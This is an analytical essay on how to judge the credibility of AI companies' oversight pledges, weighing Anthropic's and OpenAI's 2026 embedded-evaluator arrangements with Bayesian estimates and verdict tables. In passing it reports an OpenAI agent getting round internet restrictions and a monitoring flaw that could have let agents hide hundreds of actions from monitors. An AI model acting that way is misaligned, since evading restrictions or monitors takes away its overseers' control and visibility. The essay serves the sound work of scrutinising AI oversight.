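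The Pentagon dispute was expensive for Anthropic and easy to verify. The administration banned the company from Pentagon work after it refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that Anthropic will sometimes keep a rule under heavy pressure, but not that it would welcome an inspector, because the rule concerned what a customer could do with its models. A few months later, in June, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, AFP reported. That was probably expensive too, but because the government ordered the suspension, it doesn't show whether the company would have stopped by itself.

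OpenAI's pauses came after incidents. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company described a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it lifted on 28 August. It paused more work after an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Any company facing lawsuits and a federal investigation might have done the same. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests and business customers wouldn't want a model like that.

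Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also halted external cyber evaluations at the time, so outsiders may have learned less about its models during the pause.

An unforced act can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a forced one. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident that a company is sincere. If a sincere company would pause after a serious incident 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 80 per cent, seeing the pause should raise that confidence to only 54 per cent. If a sincere company would delay a model without an incident 30 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent, seeing the delay should raise it from 50 to 86 per cent.

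Anthropic's six-week delay looks like the second case, if Amodei's account is accurate. He says the company moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and alignment. But a company could present an ordinary engineering delay as caution, so evaluators with access to internal schedules could usefully check the reason for the delay.

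Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 per cent in the third quarter. If all that growth depended on new models and the delay pushed it back six weeks, revenue would be roughly 16 per cent lower than otherwise, or $2.8 billion lower in a quarter like the last one. The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing products also grow and the company may make up some of the time. Even a tenth of $2.8 billion would be more than 100 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying that quarter.

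Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future models. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait fits his argument that a company can't slow down much alone. It also suggests how much delay Anthropic will accept without a law.

The acts in the table are evidence of internal caution, but none of them gives outsiders any power over the company. A cautious company may still not want inspectors. The clearest sacrifice for outside oversight is admitting embedded evaluators, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have given up far less by doing this than they would by delaying a model. An assessor who uses the delays to support a promise about audits is assuming that cautious companies are also open to outside scrutiny, which is often untrue.

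### Regulation as a weapon against rivals

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, calls the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its interests. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead, as Olson reported.

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a licensing rule adds $1 per customer to the leader's costs and $3 to its rivals', and the rivals' costs set the market price. The price rises by $3, so the leader gains $2 per customer. The same year, Bruce Yandle described an alliance between "bootleggers and Baptists" in support of bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists wanted for moral reasons and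 bootleggers wanted because the bans closed their competitors.

Under this theory, a large developer trying to keep out small ones would want expensive rules for everyone. Anthropic's June framework covers a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a covered developer earning $600 million would pay 17 per cent. A start-up below both thresholds would pay nothing. The rule could hurt a mid-sized rival, but it wouldn't keep new companies out.

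The leaked draft also seems too lenient to burden Anthropic's rivals much. A company with that aim would want demanding licences and an agency that could easily stop its rivals' models, but the draft has neither. Its leniency fits another self-interested motive, which is protection from a government that had already banned Anthropic once and suspended its models.

Sacks and Gurley could find more support for their criticism in Amodei's November proposals. A limit that applies only above a certain capability level would not freeze the lead, because it would slow the leaders first and let others catch up. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation (training one model on another's output), which would hold back followers. There are serious security arguments for both controls, but both would also protect Anthropic's business.

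### Warnings as advertising

Critics also suspect that when a company warns that its model is dangerous, it is boasting about how powerful the model is. Anthropic warned of catastrophe while preparing a share offering that many expected to value it at $2 trillion. Restraint is also popular with voters. In the CNBC survey that UA.News relayed, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent wanted it to continue. A company could therefore gain goodwill by endorsing a pause even if it didn't expect one to happen.

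This explanation works better for warnings than for delays. A company can advertise a model's power without delaying the next one, and buyers are usually more impressed by a product they can use. Amodei announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market listing, too late to raise the price of the shares it had just sold. A sceptic could answer that the company withheld the bad news until investors had bought shares. The prospectus would help settle this, since it should show whether Anthropic warned investors that safety work might delay its models.

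An assessor can also compare what a company tells different audiences. If it tells legislators that its models may soon be uncontrollable and tells customers that they are safe to run unattended, at least one of those statements is probably marketing. Specific admissions are harder to explain as advertising, since a report that a supplier's agents broke into another company will attract few corporate customers.

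### When a company gains from its own promise

A company can benefit from a pledge and still mean it. Chemical companies protected their exports by supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty still opened their plants to inspectors. In the earlier model, a private benefit lowers C, the cost of keeping the pledge. For example, an AI company that dislikes embedded evaluators still has a reason to let them stay if their presence helps it win contracts with banks. This makes its pledge more dependable, although keeping the pledge is then only weak evidence that the company is sincere.

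Self-interest still affects what a company promises and how long the promise lasts. The evaluators may get good access to whatever the banks care about, such as data security, but poor access to research on self-improving systems. A company that supports a slowdown while it leads the market may change its mind if it falls behind. An assessor should review a self-interested pledge whenever the company's market position changes, even if the wording stays the same.

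## Reaching a verdict: two oversight statements assessed

By now an assessor has a starting probability and a lot of evidence, some of which will be misleading. The assessor can combine them using Bayes' rule, which several earlier examples used without naming it.

### Updating on the evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company sincerely wants outside evaluators. The company then lets some in. The assessor guesses that 80 per cent of sincere companies would have done so by now, and that 40 per cent of insincere ones would have done so for the publicity. Out of 100 such companies, 40 are sincere, and 32 of those admit evaluators. Of the 60 insincere ones, 24 admit evaluators. So 32 of the 56 companies that admit evaluators are sincere, and the assessor's confidence that this company is sincere rises to 57 per cent.

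The company next announces its support for an audit law. Most companies, sincere or not, would do this, so the announcement is weak evidence of sincerity. If 90 per cent of sincere companies and 75 per cent of insincere ones would make it, the assessor's confidence in the company's sincerity rises only to about 62 per cent.

Overlapping evidence inflates the assessor's confidence here, as it does with scorecards. If the assessor treats a second article about the evaluators' arrival as new evidence, confidence rises from 57 to 73 per cent. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* both described a dispute over what evaluators could publish, but both were Reuters stories.

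The inputs are also judgements. Nobody has counted how many insincere companies admit evaluators, and if the figure were 60 per cent instead of 40, the assessor's estimate after the first piece of evidence would be 47 per cent, not 57. Assessors should publish their inputs and distrust any conclusion that depends on a single one of them.

Finally, the probability that the company is sincere differs from the probability that it will keep its word. If a sincere company would keep the pledge 85 per cent of the time and an insincere one 35 per cent, a 62 per cent chance that this company is sincere implies a 66 per cent chance that it will comply.

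### A profile and three verdicts

A pledge's marks on each criterion should be listed separately, not averaged, because an average can hide a serious flaw. A pledge that scores 6 out of 10 for each of wording, conditions, enforcement, record and conduct averages 6, and so does one that scores 8, 0, 7, 8 and 7. If the second pledge scores 0 on conditions because its condition will never be met, the company will never have to do anything, however good the other marks are. Separate marks also suit different readers, since a legislator will care most about enforcement and an investor may care more about the record.

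A reader who has to act still needs a verdict, and three categories are probably enough:

- **Cheap talk**: nobody can describe a breach, or nobody would make the company pay for one.
- **Partly binding**: a clear breach would cost the company something, but it can deliver much less than its words suggest or withdraw at a bearable price.
- **Credible**: outsiders have some reason besides the company's present goodwill to expect it to keep even the costly part.

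Each verdict should include a date and how confident the assessor is in the category. That confidence can be high even when the category is cheap talk.

### OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority

In *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the international nuclear inspectorate) for AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would have to answer to an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year, and they wanted to exempt weaker models from licences and audits. According to Quartz, Altman was also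 calling for an agency to license the development of large models.

The base rates from other industries don't apply directly, because OpenAI didn't promise to do anything. The closest precedent is the chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but OpenAI's proposal came with no treaty text and no trial inspections, so it deserves far less weight.

The proposal gives a good answer to only one of the seven questions about wording, which is what the authority would do. Its threshold is "a certain capability", and its date is "eventually". The closest it comes to a pledge is suggesting that companies "could voluntarily agree" to start implementing parts of what an agency might later require, but "could" does not commit OpenAI to doing so. OpenAI could lobby against an international inspectorate without breaking a promise, though it would be contradicting the proposal.

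Governments would have to create the authority first. The proposal does reasonably well on two of the four tests of a condition, since everyone would notice a new treaty and OpenAI wouldn't be the judge of whether one existed. But a treaty is a long way off. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauds in his November essay, but a hotline wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect a data centre.

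The remaining test is whether OpenAI has worked to bring about the condition. The 2023 text proposed that companies act voluntarily first and that individual countries follow. OpenAI has since taken some steps on both. It gave the US AI Safety Institute early access to models and admitted outside assessors in November 2026. On legislation, it opposed California's SB 1047, but in September 2026 it backed parts of a federal bill that would require audits.

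It has also taken two steps that bear on international control. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He points out that the signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. They also did not ask for an authority with inspection powers.

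Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure is a sign of progress. OpenAI urged other developers to publish their figures and proposed using the measure to pace development. Publishing these figures is more useful than another endorsement, because nobody can enforce the yearly limit suggested in 2023 without some way to measure growth. OpenAI also had to reveal data about its own progress, although that data is still self-reported.

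There is little to assess on enforcement. A court can't hold OpenAI to an opinion about what the world should have, and few customers or recruits would leave because the company contradicted a three-year-old blog post. OpenAI's record and scorecard grades also matter less than usual. They might help predict whether the company would obey an international inspector, but the proposal doesn't commit the company to admitting one.

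As of December 2026, the statement is **cheap talk**, and an assessor can be about 90 per cent sure of this. The verdict concerns only what the statement commits OpenAI to, and the founders may well have been sincere.

OpenAI's best reply is that it never presented the proposal as a pledge. The founders called it "initial thinking", and a company can't set up an international agency by itself. OpenAI has since taken part in the early steps they described. These points are fair, and they justify giving OpenAI separate credit for its later actions, but they don't justify a better verdict on the 2023 text.

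A reasonable assessor could reach a different verdict on enforcement. After endorsing the letter and publishing its data, OpenAI might face more embarrassment if it fought a real proposal for inspection, and an assessor who thinks that embarrassment would be substantial could call the statement partly binding. The case for an upgrade would be stronger if OpenAI supported a treaty text with inspection powers, or if officials from several countries carried out a trial inspection. Lobbying against such a text would not change the verdict, but it would be a reason to discount the company's next endorsement.

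### What Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026

Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and the first task he gave them was to check whether the company followed its own safety practices. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers, permissions like those of internal risk teams, direct contact with employees and freedom to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

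Altman's statement, as Outlook India reported it, contained a single promise of evaluators with employee-level access. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express.

The pledge's greatest strength is that neither promise depends on what rivals or governments do. The wording is good by the standards of the White House accord. Amodei gave enough detail for outsiders to say what would count as a breach, such as deleting a finding because it was embarrassing. Anyone can test one phrase in Altman's promise. Neither man set a minimum team size or said how long the access would last, though "ongoing" rules out a single visit.

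### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, was a poor one. Accenture already had business ties with Anthropic, which will also pay for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy.

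Negotiations with other evaluators were difficult. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published.

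The agreement Anthropic announced with METR ten days later was much closer to Amodei's promise. NDTV reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work under binding confidentiality terms, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

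METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Only evaluators in Anthropic's upper tiers have these rights. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs approval to publish.

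METR's funding is also reassuring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, suggests how much the redaction clause could matter. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions freely. One of them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check,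 but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He also said the project had begun well before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it. The project therefore doesn't test the pledge, but the same argument about trade secrets will probably arise again.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI had some experience with outside review to build on. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise between 21 July and 11 August in which the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI staff escorted the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers still found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.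 The public got only a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

In October, between the pledge and the first agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, assessors will hear less than they should, whatever the reason for the dismissals. By contrast, Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had dropped contract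 terms that required employees' silence and let it cancel stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their tasks with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
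| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
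| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These are worthwhile projects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide source code, training data, unreleased model versions and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Four months is also long by recent standards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

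Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the arrangement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are better than those of the summer exercise.

But together the projects fall short of employee-level access. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, which Amodei put first. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good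 answer.

Goodfire's independence is a separate worry. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, citing a report in The Information, says a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire would not be an ideal evaluator of Anthropic either.

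### Who could stop the evaluators from being sent away

Neither company appears to have protected its evaluators from dismissal. OpenAI wouldn't even need to dismiss Apollo or Transluce, because their pilots end automatically. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners and their regulator can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

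Still, evaluators make this pledge easier to police than most. If Anthropic locks METR out of a system, METR knows at once and can tell the public, so *p*, the chance that outsiders catch a breach, is high. *R*, the penalty for a breach, is less certain. The White House accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator, so Anthropic could drop METR, keep Accenture and still comply. Deception law might apply if a company advertised employee-like access that it wasn't giving. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since its listing around 19 November, which Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time in *AI #195*. Both risks would be much smaller for a company that ended the access openly.

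The companies' records are mixed. Anthropic had retreated from a commitment before it withdrew its promise to pause. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released a model under level-three protections without the detailed warning-sign tests included in that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed the scheme, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Under the categories set out earlier, Anthropic rewrote the pledge before the pledge fell due.

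### Putting numbers on the pledge

We can use the methods from earlier sections to judge roughly whether, in September 2027, a year after the pledge, an outside team will have employee-like access and freedom to publish.

For Anthropic, suppose *a*, the chance that it would do this without any pledge, is 0.4, because METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Suppose *k*, the effect of the pledge itself, is 0.25, near the top of the range for a promise that outsiders can check but that carries no penalty if broken. The starting probability is then 0.55. Anthropic kept its 2023 promise to share information with governments but withdrew its promise to pause, which lowers the estimate to (0.55 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6, or 0.53. It then admitted METR within five weeks. If 90 per cent of companies that will keep such a pledge would have done the same, and 50 per cent of those that won't keep it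 would have too, the estimate rises to 0.67.

For OpenAI, which had less of this kind of access in place, suppose *a* is 0.2 and *k* is again 0.25, for a starting probability of 0.40. OpenAI kept its promise on sharing information, rewrote its pledge of computing power for safety research, and assigned none of the risk tiers it had promised for new models. Counting one promise kept out of three gives (0.40 × 4 + 1) ÷ 7, or 0.37. A company that will eventually give full access might start with narrow pilots 40 per cent of the time, while one that never will might stop at them 80 per cent of the time, so the estimate falls to 0.23. OpenAI denies that the missing tiers broke its promise. If the assessor leaves them out, the final estimate is 0.28.

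The criticism in Mother Jones and Mowshowitz's newsletter shouldn't lower OpenAI's figure again, because both describe the pilots that the calculation already includes. The calculation also excludes the AI Safety Index because its evidence stops in June.

| Criterion | OpenAI's 2023 proposal | Anthropic's 2026 pledge | OpenAI's 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting expectation | No promise to keep | 0.55 | 0.40 |
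| Wording | No conduct would break it | Detailed, but with no minimum term | One testable phrase |
| Conditions | Governments must create an authority | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | METR can complain; no clear penalty | Assessors can complain about narrower projects |
| Record | Little to apply it to | Mixed | Weaker |
| Scorecards (June 2026) | Little bearing | C+ on risk assessment; one reviewer saw no independent audit | C+ on risk assessment; more varied outside testers |
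| Conduct since | Endorsed a letter, published data | Admitted METR within five weeks | Began four limited pilots after nine weeks |

### The verdicts on the pledge

**Anthropic, December 2026.** An assessor can be about 75 per cent sure that this statement is partly binding. The company has delivered most of what Amodei described, and METR would notice if it withdrew any of it. But nothing outside the company obliges it to keep METR, and METR's presence has not yet caused it a setback comparable to a delayed model.

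Anthropic's best reply is that it acted before anyone forced it to, gave up its veto, and had already asked in June for a law requiring outside tests. A company planning to drop its evaluators would be unwise to ask for such a law. A sceptic can answer that the bill Anthropic later circulated would have let evaluators certify themselves.

An assessor who gave most weight to conduct could call the pledge credible, since few companies have given critics access so quickly on such terms. One who gave most weight to enforcement could side with Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The pledge's credibility should rise if METR publishes something that hurts a product launch and keeps its access, or if Anthropic signs a contract that requires long notice before it ends the access. It should fall if METR calls a redaction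 unjustified and Anthropic refuses to reverse it, or if METR leaves and Accenture stays.

**OpenAI's December 2026 statement is partly binding, but only just.** An assessor can be about 60 per cent sure of this verdict, and the most likely alternative is cheap talk. OpenAI went beyond talk by opening unreleased models and internal records to people who can publish criticism. But it has so far fallen well short of the only testable phrase in Altman's pledge, and the main penalty has been bad press.

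OpenAI's best reply is that this is a first phase in a field with no settled standards. According to Boise State Public Radio, Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's frontier assurance work, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. OpenAI has also published protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which a company planning a token exercise might not have written.

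Reasonable assessors will differ mostly on how to read Altman's wording. OpenAI's first attempt fell short if he promised employee-level access and nothing less, but it counts as a start if he promised only to move towards that. The next few months should help to settle this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement, which OpenAI says it intends to follow with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. The verdict should improve if that happens and an assessor gets access to Slack, unsupervised conversations with staff and the job of checking OpenAI's compliance. If the pilots end in the spring and nothing replaces them, the verdict should be cheap talk.

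### The commonest errors

- **Judging by liking for the company.** A good check is to swap the names. Readers who object to OpenAI's right to redact Apollo's reports should be at least as troubled that Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence in November, and readers who excused Anthropic should ask whether they would accept the same explanation from OpenAI.
- **Treating an untested pledge as kept.** METR has desks at Anthropic, but the hard part of the promise falls due when METR wants to publish something that could cost the company a great deal of money.
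- **Crediting a pledge with earlier work.** The summer exercise at OpenAI took place before Altman's promise, and METR's November report on Anthropic came from a project that began before Amodei's.
- **Reading "cheap talk" as "lie".** An assessor who makes this mistake will either accuse honest people of bad faith or, to avoid doing so, upgrade statements that commit them to nothing.
- **Leaving off the date.** On 5 October an assessor could fairly have called Anthropic's pledge doubtful, because the company was reportedly still asking for control over what evaluators published. Ten days later that verdict was out of date.
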